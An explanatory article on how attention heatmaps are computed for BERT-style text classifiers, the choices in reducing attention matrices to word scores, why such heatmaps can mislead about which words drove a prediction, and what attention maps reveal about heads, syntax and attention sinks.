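# Attention heatmaps in BERT-style text classifiers: how they are made, what they show and how they mislead

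## How a BERT classifier produces an attention heatmap

An attention heatmap colours the words of a text, or the cells of a word-by-word grid, according to weights that a language model computed while processing the text. Researchers and developers often use one to look inside a text classifier, a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review. The heatmap alone doesn't show whether the darkest word decided the label, though readers naturally assume it did. To judge that, they need to know what the weights are and how they were processed before being displayed.

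The standard model for these heatmaps is Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two stages. During pre-training, the model learned to predict a random 15% of the tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, and to tell whether one passage followed another. During fine-tuning, they added a small output layer and adjusted the whole model on labelled examples of a particular task.

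### From text to label

Take an invented example, a one-line film review: "the film was not good". Suppose that a fine-tuned BERT classifier predicts the label negative.

The model's tokenizer splits the review into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Each of the five words here is common enough to be a single token, but the tokenizer would split a rare word into pieces. It also adds two special tokens, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, for a total of seven. [SEP] marks the end of a segment of text. If a task involves two texts, such as a question and a passage, BERT takes both in one sequence, with [SEP] between them.

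Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the standard size. The starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position and one for the segment it belongs to. At this point the vector for "good" contains no information about "not". Twelve layers then update the vectors one after another. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer outputs one new vector per token, so in later layers the vector at "good" can contain information about "not" and the rest of the sentence.

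The classifier uses only one of the seven final vectors, the one at [CLS], written here as C. The matrix W holds the weights learned for the task, with one row per label. The class probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Devlin and colleagues note that C does not meaningfully represent the sentence until the model is fine-tuned.

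Some BERT classifiers don't rely on [CLS]. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes a variant called MaxPoolBERT, which takes the largest value of each vector component across all tokens and layers. A heatmap of [CLS] attention weights is harder to justify for such a model, because [CLS] no longer has a special role in the classification.

BERT-style models are encoders, which turn text into vectors and do not generate text. They are tiny by 2026 standards (BERT-base has 110 million parameters), but the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends them where the input is bounded and the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score. Roitman reports that BERT-based models rank results in Walmart's search engine, and lists content moderation and request routing among the uses of fast decision models in general.

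The reason is mostly cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-family encoders with two prompted large models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four standard benchmarks. The encoders were competitive in quality, often better, and ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster. Both large models have since been replaced by newer ones, so the quality comparison may have shifted, but generating an answer token by token still takes more computation than producing a label in a single pass. Download figures give a rough idea of how widely encoders are used. According to a community article on Hugging Face (2025), a platform for sharing models, text encoders account for more than 45% of downloads from the 50 most-downloaded publishers, compared with 9.5% for text-generating decoders. These figures exclude people who use large models through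 a company's private interface.

### The attention formula

The numbers in a heatmap come from the attention step. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defined this step for the Transformer, the architecture on which BERT builds. The model multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers in BERT-base. The query is often described as what a token is looking for, the key as what it contains and the value as what it passes on. These descriptions are a mnemonic, and training does not label the vectors this way.

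To update the vector at [CLS], the model takes the query of [CLS] and computes its dot product with the key of every token, [CLS] included: it multiplies matching components and adds up the results. That gives seven scores. It divides each score by the square root of the vector length d, here √64 = 8, and softmax turns the seven results into seven weights. The output is the sum of the seven value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the whole operation is one line:

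Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of components, d, in the query and key vectors. If the components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d, so vectors with more components tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish, which makes training difficult.

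The part in front of V is the attention matrix, and an attention heatmap draws nothing else. Softmax works on it row by row. If s(i, j) is the scaled score between the query of token i and the key of token j, the weight is

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, n))]

An exponential is always positive, so no attention weight can be negative, and none can mark a word as counting against the predicted label. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators in the row, so the weights in a row sum to 1, and one token's weight can rise only if others fall. The exponential also magnifies differences between scores. The ratio of two weights in a row is the exponential of the gap between their scores, so a gap of 1.2 makes one weight more than three times the other.

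BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each head uses its own three learned matrices to compute an attention matrix, so every input produces 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices. The five-word film review has seven tokens, which gives 49 weights per matrix and 7,056 in total. An input of 512 tokens gives about 38 million. Every heatmap therefore involves a choice of which matrices to show or how to merge them.

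Even all 144 matrices together leave out much of the computation. They do not record the value vectors, so a large weight may multiply a vector that contributes little. Each layer also adds a token's old vector back to the output of the attention step (a residual connection), so information can pass up through the layers without showing in any weight. Above the first layer, a weight on "good" is a weight on the vector at that position, which by then also contains some information from other tokens. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give this mixing as the likely reason that attention weights do not generally explain predictions, a conclusion that other researchers have partly disputed.

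### Reading a row and a column

In a grid, the query token labels the row and the reference token labels the column. Suppose that in one attention map from the last layer, the [CLS] row for the invented review looks like this:

| Query token | [CLS] | the | film | was | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | .08 | .04 | .06 | .05 | .12 | .15 | .50 |

The row gives the proportions in which attention mixes the tokens' vectors before adding the result to the vector at [CLS]. Half of the mix comes from [SEP], which is not a word, and the five words share .42. Among the words, "good" has the largest weight, .15, although the predicted label is negative. A weight measures only how much of a vector goes into the mix, so the heatmap would show the same weight whether "good" had pushed the model towards positive or had combined with "not" to push it towards negative.

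The classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so the other six rows of a last-layer matrix do not affect the label. In lower layers, any row can affect the label because its output feeds into the layers above.

The "not" column shows the weight that each of the seven tokens places on "not", starting with .12 from [CLS]. These weights need not sum to 1, and their total can be anywhere between 0 and 7. If a column is dark from top to bottom, that token's vector goes into the mix at every position. The grid is not symmetric, because the weight from "film" to "good" uses the query of "film" and the key of "good", while the weight from "good" to "film" uses the query of "good" and the key of "film". If a plot's axes are unlabelled, the reader can identify them by adding up the numbers, since each query token's weights sum to 1 whether the plot shows them as a row or a column.

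The word "query" can confuse readers who know it from search engines, where it means the whole text that a user types. In attention, each token has its own query. Both meanings apply when a BERT model scores how well a document fits a search. The model takes the user's text and the document as one sequence, and every token in that sequence, including those from the document, has its own attention query.

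### Grids, coloured text and lines

Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020), in *AttViz*, trace the token-by-token grid to early work on attention in machine translation, where one axis held the source sentence and the other its translation. For a BERT classifier, both axes hold the same tokens. The grid shows every weight in a matrix, so it works for seven tokens but is too crowded to read with five hundred.

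Most non-specialists will see attention weights as coloured text, where the text is printed once and each word has a coloured background that is darker for higher weights. This display needs exactly one number per word, so someone has to pick a row or collapse the grid in some other way first. With the [CLS] row above, "good" gets the darkest background of the five words and "not" a slightly lighter one. The .50 on [SEP] disappears if the display leaves out special tokens. How dark .15 looks depends on the colour scale.

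The third common display uses lines. Vig (2019) presented BertViz, a free tool, in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. It shows the tokens in two columns, with query tokens on the left and the tokens they attend to on the right. A line joins each pair of tokens. The line is more opaque when the weight is larger, and its colour identifies the head. Selecting one token on the left leaves only its lines, which is equivalent to reading one row of the grid. A "model view" shows thumbnails of all heads in all layers, and a "neuron view" shows the query and key vectors behind a weight. For BERT, the user can also restrict the lines to those from one text of a pair to the other.

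Vig's tool *BertViz* counts layers from zero, so the last layer of BERT-base is number 11. The sample code in its documentation loads the general pre-trained BERT, which has learned no sentiment labels. To see a classifier's attention, users have to load the fine-tuned version. Vig also warns in the documentation that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions directly, and refers users who want such explanations to other methods.

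AttViz, the tool of Škrlj and colleagues, shows coloured tokens beside the class probabilities, which suits classification better. But it colours each token by the diagonal of the matrix, which is the weight the token places on itself. In the film review, the diagonal and the [CLS] row share only the .08 in the top left corner. Two heatmaps of the same sentence, from the same head of the same model, can therefore highlight different words, and readers can't tell why unless they know which numbers set the colours. Škrlj and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on BBC news in five topics and show a business item in which "trillion" and "uk" stand out. In most documents the first token also stood out. They suggest that pre-training to predict the next token might be the cause, but this fits BERT poorly, since it learned to predict masked tokens anywhere in the text.

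### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. A heatmap can be plausible simply because it highlights the words a human would have picked, such as "trillion" in a business story.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. To show that an explanation can help people without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the more sensible-looking heatmaps would accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness,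 and they prefer to treat it as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property.

Researchers can't directly observe a model's decision process, so they use proxies. For highlighted words, they usually use the deletion test, in which they remove or mask the words and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. DeYoung and colleagues write this drop as m(x) − m(x \ r), where m(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and m(x \ r) is the probability of the same class without the highlighted words r. For example, removing "not" from the review leaves "the film was good". If the probability of the negative class then falls sharply, the prediction depended on "not", regardless of its rank among the attention weights.

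In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from film-review sentences and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Unlike an attention weight, this change can be positive or negative. For a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", one of their networks recognised the negative verdict better without the word "revelatory". Their models were recurrent networks, an older design than BERT.

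In the running example, removing "good" leaves "the film was not", which hardly any reviewer would write. This weakens the test, because a change in the prediction may be due as much to the broken sentence as to the missing word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives this shift away from normal input as one reason to treat deletion scores as specific diagnostic tests and to read them alongside other properties of an explanation.

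## Reducing many attention matrices to one score per word

Coloured text can show only one number per word, which is what a deletion test produces, but BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices. Whoever writes the plotting code has to reduce these matrices to one score per word, and their choices can determine which word is darkest.

### Layers, heads and rows

A common method averages the last layer's 12 heads and keeps only the [CLS] row. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) uses this method, under the name CLS-A, on the grounds that all the information a BERT classifier uses passes through [CLS]. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) reports that researchers most often average over all the layers as well as the heads.

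The last layer is the natural choice because its [CLS] row feeds straight into the label, but by then every vector already contains information from other positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested [CLS] attention weights in a small six-layer Transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared those changes with the weights. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, was .69 in the first layer, −.11 in the third and .29 in the last. A heatmap of that model's first layer would therefore have been a fair guide to which words mattered, but one of its third layer would have been useless.

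Averaging over heads can hide a word that one head concentrates on. Suppose one head gives "not" a weight of .60, the other eleven give it .01, and all 12 give "good" .10. The mean is .06 for "not" and .10 for "good", so "good" is darker in the heatmap. Taking the maximum instead gives .60 and .10, so "not" is much darker. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, warn that the mean and the maximum can give very different explanations. Agreement between them doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right, either. In the paper's example, a single-layer classifier scored a review for sentiment. The mean and the maximum both ranked "popular" first, but none of the five other scoring methods tested did.

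Instead of using the [CLS] row, some researchers average each column, which shows how much weight a token receives from all positions. In the film review, [CLS] gives "not" .12 and "good" .15. If the other six tokens each gave "not" .30 and "good" .05, the column averages would be .27 and .06, so "not" would score higher than "good". That reversal would be hard to justify in the last layer, where only the [CLS] row affects the label, but column averages make more sense in lower layers.

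### Word pieces

If the reviewer had used a rarer word than "good", the tokenizer might have split it into three pieces with weights of .06, .05 and .04. Adding the weights gives the word a score of .15, which makes it the darkest in the review. Taking the maximum gives .06 and taking the mean gives .05, both well below the .12 for "not".

All these rules are in use. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) sums the weights that other tokens place on a split word's pieces and averages the weights that the pieces place on others, so each word's row still sums to 1. About 8% of the words in its newspaper data needed merging. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reverses the two rules and mistakenly states that the rows still sum to 1. In the example, averaging the weights on the split word would leave the [CLS] row with a total of .90, and summing the split word's own three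 rows would give a total of 3 before any columns are merged.

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) averages the scores of a word's pieces, and *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) takes the maximum. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses only the first piece, but for word vectors rather than attention weights. For raw attention, the sum is the best justified choice, because the weights are shares of a mix and the three pieces together supply .15 of it. This reasoning doesn't apply to scores that are not shares.

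### Special tokens

Most coloured-text displays omit [CLS] and [SEP]. The remaining weights are usually divided by their total, here .42, so that they sum to 1 again.

| | the | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the [CLS] row | .04 | .06 | .05 | .12 | .15 |
| After dropping [CLS] and [SEP] | .095 | .143 | .119 | .286 | .357 |

"Good" now appears to receive more than a third of the attention, and 58% of the weight is no longer shown. This distorts comparisons within the review very little, because "good" still has 1.25 times the weight of "not". It distorts comparisons between texts more, because the second row of the table would be identical if the five words had received a total of only .042, in the same proportions.

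*Opening the Black Box* (2023) follows this practice to make faint patterns visible. *Grad-SAM* (2022), a method that combines attention with gradients, goes further and sets the score of special tokens to minus infinity because they "cannot provide for good explanations". This reason concerns what readers will find useful and leaves open whether the model used those positions. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) argues that conclusions drawn only from attention between words are unwarranted if attention to special tokens matters to the model's prediction.

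The order of averaging and renormalising also matters. For example, one head might give "not" .02 and "good" .06, with the rest going to special tokens, while another gives them .50 and .30. Averaging the heads first gives "not" .26 and "good" .18, and renormalising keeps that order. Renormalising each head first makes the head that gave the words little weight count as much as the other, so "good" scores .56 and "not" .44.

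### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to deal with the mixing of information between layers. It traces the weights back from the top of the model to the input tokens. To account for the residual connections, rollout averages each layer's attention matrix A (usually the mean over heads) with the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

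Each row of Â still sums to 1. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = Â(L) × Â(L−1) × … × Â(1)

Each entry of R is the total weight of all routes from an input token to a given final position. The weight of a route is the product of the weights along it. For a classifier, the heatmap shows the [CLS] row of R.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to follow the arithmetic. With a semicolon between rows, the matrices are:

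- Layer 1: A = [.5 .5; .2 .8], so Â = [.75 .25; .10 .90]
- Layer 2: A = [.9 .1; .4 .6], so Â = [.95 .05; .20 .80]

The first row of the product gives token 1 a score of .95 × .75 + .05 × .10 = .7175, and token 2 a score of .95 × .25 + .05 × .90 = .2825. The last layer alone gives token 2 only .10. Most of token 2's score in the product, .2375, comes from one route, on which position 1 picks up information from token 2 in the first layer and keeps it through the second. The last layer's matrix does not show that route.

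These numbers depend heavily on the half-and-half split. Without the identity matrix, token 2 would get .53 and overtake token 1. If attention's share were one fifth instead of one half, token 2 would get .117. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated the actual proportions in pre-trained BERT-base from vector lengths. Other tokens accounted for about 19% of a position's new vector on average, compared with about 49% under rollout's assumption, so rollout spreads information between tokens much faster than BERT does.

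Attention rollout ignores most of what happens in a layer. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that it omits the value vectors and the matrix that transforms them afterwards, normalisation (a step that rescales each vector), and the feed-forward networks. Rollout also doesn't depend on the class, so a text's heatmap is the same for "negative" as for "positive". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, and it holds equally for text.

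In deep models, rollout can also make the rows of the matrix nearly identical. In the toy example, the two rows of Â give token 1 scores of .75 and .10 after layer 1, a gap of .65. After layer 2 the gap is .4875, a quarter smaller. Twelve layers that each shrank the gap by a quarter would leave about 3% of it, and the [CLS] row would look almost like any other token's row. Biccari and colleagues proved that when this contraction is strong, every row of the rollout matrix is close to the average row. They measured contraction that strengthened with depth in Transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic data. Those measurements don't establish how strong it is in a BERT text classifier, but where it is strong, a rollout heatmap shows which tokens are prominent in every row and hardly anything specific to [CLS].

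Rollout had mixed results in tests. In the verb model, it raised the correlation with the word-replacement scores from .29 to .71 at the last layer. Abnar and Zuidema also tried 100 film-review sentences on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and compared the scores with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. The correlation was .09 for raw attention and .13 for rollout, both close to zero.

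### Weighting by vector length

The most obvious thing that attention weights leave out is the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each weight by the norm (length) of the vector it applies to. If α is the weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output transformations, the score is ‖αf(x)‖, which equals α‖f(x)‖. The attention output is a sum of these weighted vectors, so a large weight on a very short vector adds little to it.

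Suppose that in the film review the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.25 for [SEP], 0.9 for "good" and 1.2 for "not". The scores are .50 × 0.25 = .125 for [SEP], .15 × 0.9 = .135 for "good" and .12 × 1.2 = .144 for "not". [SEP] falls from first place to third, and "not" overtakes "good". These lengths are invented but not extreme. In pre-trained BERT-base on Wikipedia text, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's average, and varied much more in some heads.

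For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −.69, so the heaviest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. This gives some support for leaving [SEP] out of heatmaps, at least for a model without fine-tuning. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −.06. Rarer words had longer vectors, so norm weighting tends to darken them compared with a plain attention heatmap.

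The same idea offers a better way to merge heads. Head outputs add up as vectors, so one can sum a token's contributions over all 12 heads and then take the length of the sum. Unlike averaging attention weights, this accounts for contributions that point in opposite directions and cancel in the model.

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) combined these scores across layers using rollout's multiplication. They fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs that may entail or contradict each other (MNLI), and social media posts with hate speech (HateXplain). For each text, they compared the [CLS] row with a gradient-based score. The table gives the average rank correlations.

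| Scores multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half residual | −.24 | −.05 | .13 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half residual | .48 | .55 | .48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | .73 | .75 | .66 |
| GlobEnc: also both normalisation steps | .77 | .78 | .72 |

The first row is standard rollout, whose word scores on film reviews had a slight negative correlation with gradient scores. Adding components didn't always help, and with only the first of the two normalisation steps, the correlation on SST-2 fell to −.21. Gradient scores are only a proxy for what the model used, so the .77 correlation shows that the two methods agree but doesn't establish that either is faithful. Still, these results leave little reason to prefer standard rollout for a BERT classifier.

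### Choosing a matrix for each input

Mylonas and colleagues' method, OPTIMUS, uses a test to choose the reduction. It can average the heads, multiply them or select one, and it can do the same with the layers. It can then take the [CLS] row, the [CLS] column, or the mean or maximum of each column. For BERT-base, these options give 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 candidate heatmaps per text. To choose among them, OPTIMUS runs a deletion test, replacing each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measuring how far the probability falls. A candidate scores well if it ranks the tokens with the largest falls highest.

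They tested it with BERT and DistilBERT on seven datasets covering hate speech, biomedicine, sentiment and sentence pairs. Compared with the usual averaging, it raised BERT's score from .246 to .636 on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and from .455 to .528 on HateXplain. Both results beat integrated gradients, which scored .277 and .487.

These gains are overstated because the same score is used to pick the best matrix and to evaluate it. Mylonas and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with human rationales, the words that people marked as justifying a label, using the area under the precision-recall curve (higher means a closer match). Picking a matrix for each input raised this area from .411 to .500 on e-SNLI, but only from .366 to .369 on HateXplain, where integrated gradients reached .391. On average, using one fixed combination for a whole dataset did better than choosing a separate one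 for each text.

To choose a matrix, the method has to measure the fall in probability for every token, and those falls are already one score per word. Sorting the tokens by them would get the highest possible selection score, so it is unclear what the attention matrix adds. The search is also slow, taking 132 seconds for an average film review, compared with about a hundredth of a second for a fixed recipe.

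### Learning the reduction from human rationales

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) reports that preliminary experiments with BERT-like models showed "little hope" of finding a particular head or layer that highlights the words a person would. The paper gives no numbers for this, and its main experiments used recurrent networks, where adding layers made it harder to obtain plausible attention maps under every training technique tried. The report is therefore weak evidence about BERT, though it is consistent with the other evidence.

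Mihaila's ExpNet combines attention heads rather than choosing one. For each token, it takes the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. A small neural network turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the token is important. Mihaila trained it on human rationales for two tasks and tested it on a third, using film reviews (SST-2), sentences that linguists judge ungrammatical (CoLA) and hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain). The table shows F1, which combines the share of marked words that are in the human rationale with the share of the rationale that the method finds.

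| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | .398 | .468 | .473 |
| Best of 12 established methods | .350 | .356 | .396 |
| Last-layer attention, mean over heads | .327 | .353 | .362 |
| Rollout | .133 | .347 | .356 |
| Random marking | .258 | .387 | .293 |

ExpNet scores highest on all three datasets, but the comparison is uneven. On CoLA, random marking beats all 12 established methods. Mihaila had those methods mark 15 tokens per sentence, which was nearly every token in many CoLA sentences, while ExpNet could mark fewer. On SST-2, ExpNet found 66% of the rationale words, but only 28.5% of the words it marked were correct, compared with 39% for the best competing method. Its heatmaps of film reviews would contain more highlights, and a larger share of them would be wrong.

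Some of the "human" rationales also came from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It generated the training rationales for SST-2 and CoLA, while people marked the test sets. The version of ExpNet that Mihaila tested on HateXplain therefore learned only from rationales generated by a language model.

A match with the rationales is evidence of plausibility, whoever writes them. Mihaila openly chooses plausibility as the goal, arguing that deletion tests feed the model unnatural text. But ExpNet's training target contains no information about what the classifier relied on. If a classifier had learned to label every review that mentions a certain actor as negative, people would not mark the actor's name, and ExpNet would learn to give such names low scores.

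A match could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if models tend to use the words that people use. *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (2020) offers a hint of this. When BERT correctly flagged a sentence with a spelling error, it was 11.7% more confident if the words in the human rationale also had the most attention. The paper notes that this could also be because easy examples have obvious rationales.

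ExpNet's own results give a reason for doubt. On HateXplain, it matched human judgement best when it used only the 12 weights from each token to [CLS]. That version scored .503, better than the full version and the one using the weights from [CLS] to each token (.484). Yet the token-to-[CLS] weights come from the last layer, where only the weights from [CLS] affect the label. They may reflect useful information from the layers below, but changing them would not change the label.

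## What attention maps show about heads and layers

Attention weights are a poor measure of how much each word matters to a prediction, but they record exactly how each head mixes the tokens' value vectors. A head's attention map is therefore the natural place to start for studying how the head routes information, as opposed to why the model chose a label. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues drew this distinction in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), where they argued that a head that has learned a grammatical relation is an important finding about the model, even if a classifier built on the model doesn't always use that head.

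A map can help show whether a head's attention depends on position, grammar or delimiters (special tokens and punctuation marks). These overlap so much in English that a map of one sentence rarely shows which one the attention depends on, and each possibility needs its own further test.

### Five recurring patterns

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva et al. (2019) inspected attention maps from BERT-base before and after fine-tuning and found the same few patterns repeatedly. In a vertical band, nearly every query token attends to the same token, so one column is dark from top to bottom. In a diagonal, each token attends to the one before or after it. Some maps combine a band with a diagonal. Blocks appear when the input contains two texts and tokens attend mostly within their own text. They called all other maps heterogeneous.

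To count the patterns, they labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a small image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of .86. They ran the classifier on up to 1,000 examples from each of seven tasks. Heterogeneous maps made up between 32% (on MRPC, a paraphrase task) and 61% (on QQP, pairs of questions from Quora) of the maps. They treat these figures as upper bounds on the share of heads that could capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separators, because a map with no clear shape may not follow grammar.

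The shapes describe what happens within one layer. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) found the same five patterns, but the bands and diagonals faded when it traced each head's output back to the input tokens. The blocks stayed visible up to layer 4, which suggests that the first layers gather context mainly within each text.

### Position or grammar?

Positional patterns are the easiest to check, by averaging a head's weights at each token distance over many texts. Across 1,000 Wikipedia segments, Clark and colleagues found four heads in pre-trained BERT-base that put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next token.

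Adding up whole maps is less reliable. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) found that maps summed over many inputs looked diagonal even in the last layer, where a single text's map consists mainly of columns. This is probably because commas and full stops fall in different places in each text, so their columns blur in the sum while the diagonal stays in place.

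It is harder to show that a head tracks grammar, because grammatically related words are often neighbours. In "the film was not good", a head that always attends to the next word links "the" to its noun without using grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues had this problem when they looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, because the candidates they found had diagonal maps.

Clark and colleagues compared attention heads with a baseline that uses only the distance between words. In newspaper sentences with annotated grammar, they took the word to which a head gave the most weight, leaving out [CLS] and [SEP], as its prediction of the grammatically related word. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, using whichever distance worked best for the relation.

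| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | layer 8, head 11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | layer 8, head 10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | layer 9, head 6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | layer 8, head 2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | layer 4, head 10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | layer 7, head 6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

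The first three rows are strong evidence that a head follows something other than distance, and BERT learned this without any grammatical labels. The fifth row shows why the baseline matters, since the head scores 70.4% but distance alone gives 70.2%. Each row reports the best of 144 heads, so small margins are weak evidence.

One head also did well at coreference, the task of linking expressions that refer to the same thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main words of the two mentions and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

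No single head parses whole sentences well, but the heads together contain more information. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find the word that governs each word in a sentence, using a weighted sum of all the heads' attention. It was right for 61% of words, and for 77% when it also had standard word vectors. A classifier that used word vectors and the distance between words, but no attention, was right for 58%.

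Later work largely confirmed these findings. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) also found specialist heads for some relations but no general parsing head, in both BERT and its successor RoBERTa. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) estimated that about 85% of the syntactic information in a sentence is available to the heads, but found that none of BERT's heads computes weights that closely resemble a syntax tree. A researcher who looked only at the maps would therefore underestimate what the model has learned about grammar.

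None of these comparisons shows that BERT needs its grammatical heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested this by intervening during training. Heads that focus on a word's syntactic neighbours emerged abruptly, followed by an abrupt rise in grammatical ability. Suppressing these heads for too long damaged the model's performance and prevented them from forming later. This is much better evidence than any attention map that the heads matter, but it concerns how BERT learns language and doesn't show what a fine-tuned classifier uses.

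### Why so much weight goes to [SEP]

In layers 6 to 10 of pre-trained BERT-base, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues measured this on segments that were mostly 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given those two tokens about 1/64 of the total. Heads attend heavily to [CLS] in early layers, to [SEP] in middle layers, and to full stops and commas near the top.

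Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", an operation that changes almost nothing. In the head for direct objects, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while most words that are not nouns, and so have no verb to attend to, attend to [SEP]. They also found evidence against the idea that [SEP] gathers a summary of the text for other tokens to read. If it did, its own row should spread weight over the whole text, but over 90% of that weight goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

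"What Does BERT Look At?" uses gradients to measure how strongly a small change in each attention weight would affect the model's error in predicting masked words. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for those weights are very small, so a little more or less attention to [SEP] hardly alters the output.

This is good evidence, but only about small changes. If a head moved half its weight from [SEP] to ordinary words, more of their value vectors would be added to the output and could change it a great deal. The weight on [SEP] may therefore matter because it keeps other vectors out. Dropping special tokens and rescaling the rest hides that weight, and can make a nearly idle head appear to strongly prefer certain words.

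Later work supports the no-op account. Kobayashi and colleagues took vector length into account and found that [SEP] contributes little. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) examines a head in BERT-base fine-tuned to classify the sentence pairs of MNLI. The head often put nearly all its weight on [SEP], full stops and commas, whose value vectors were small. Its output was then close to zero, and the residual connection carried each token's old vector forward almost unchanged.

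They attribute the behaviour to the softmax formula. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head has no direct way to attend to nothing. Softmax also cannot produce an exact zero. In a row of 128 tokens, if the other 127 have equal scores, one token needs a score 9.4 higher than theirs to receive .99 of the weight, and 11.8 higher to receive .999. Training keeps widening this gap, which requires extreme values elsewhere in the network. More than 97% of the extreme values in the two layers they checked occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas.

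To test the explanation, Bondarenko and colleagues pre-trained BERT-base again with a modified softmax that stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero. With their setting, any weight below about .029 becomes exactly 0. The largest activations fell from about 735 to 20, and the model predicted masked words at least as well as before. Heads could still leave a token nearly unchanged, but they no longer needed extreme values to do it.

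### Attention sinks and vertical bands

Researchers now call tokens such as [SEP] attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than its meaning or contribution would justify. The name comes from work on text-generating models, where the sink is usually the first token, but the BERT findings of 2019 describe the same phenomenon. *What are you sinking?* (2025) confirmed the early trend, finding that heads in BERT-base specialise entirely in [CLS] in the early layers and in [SEP] in the middle ones.

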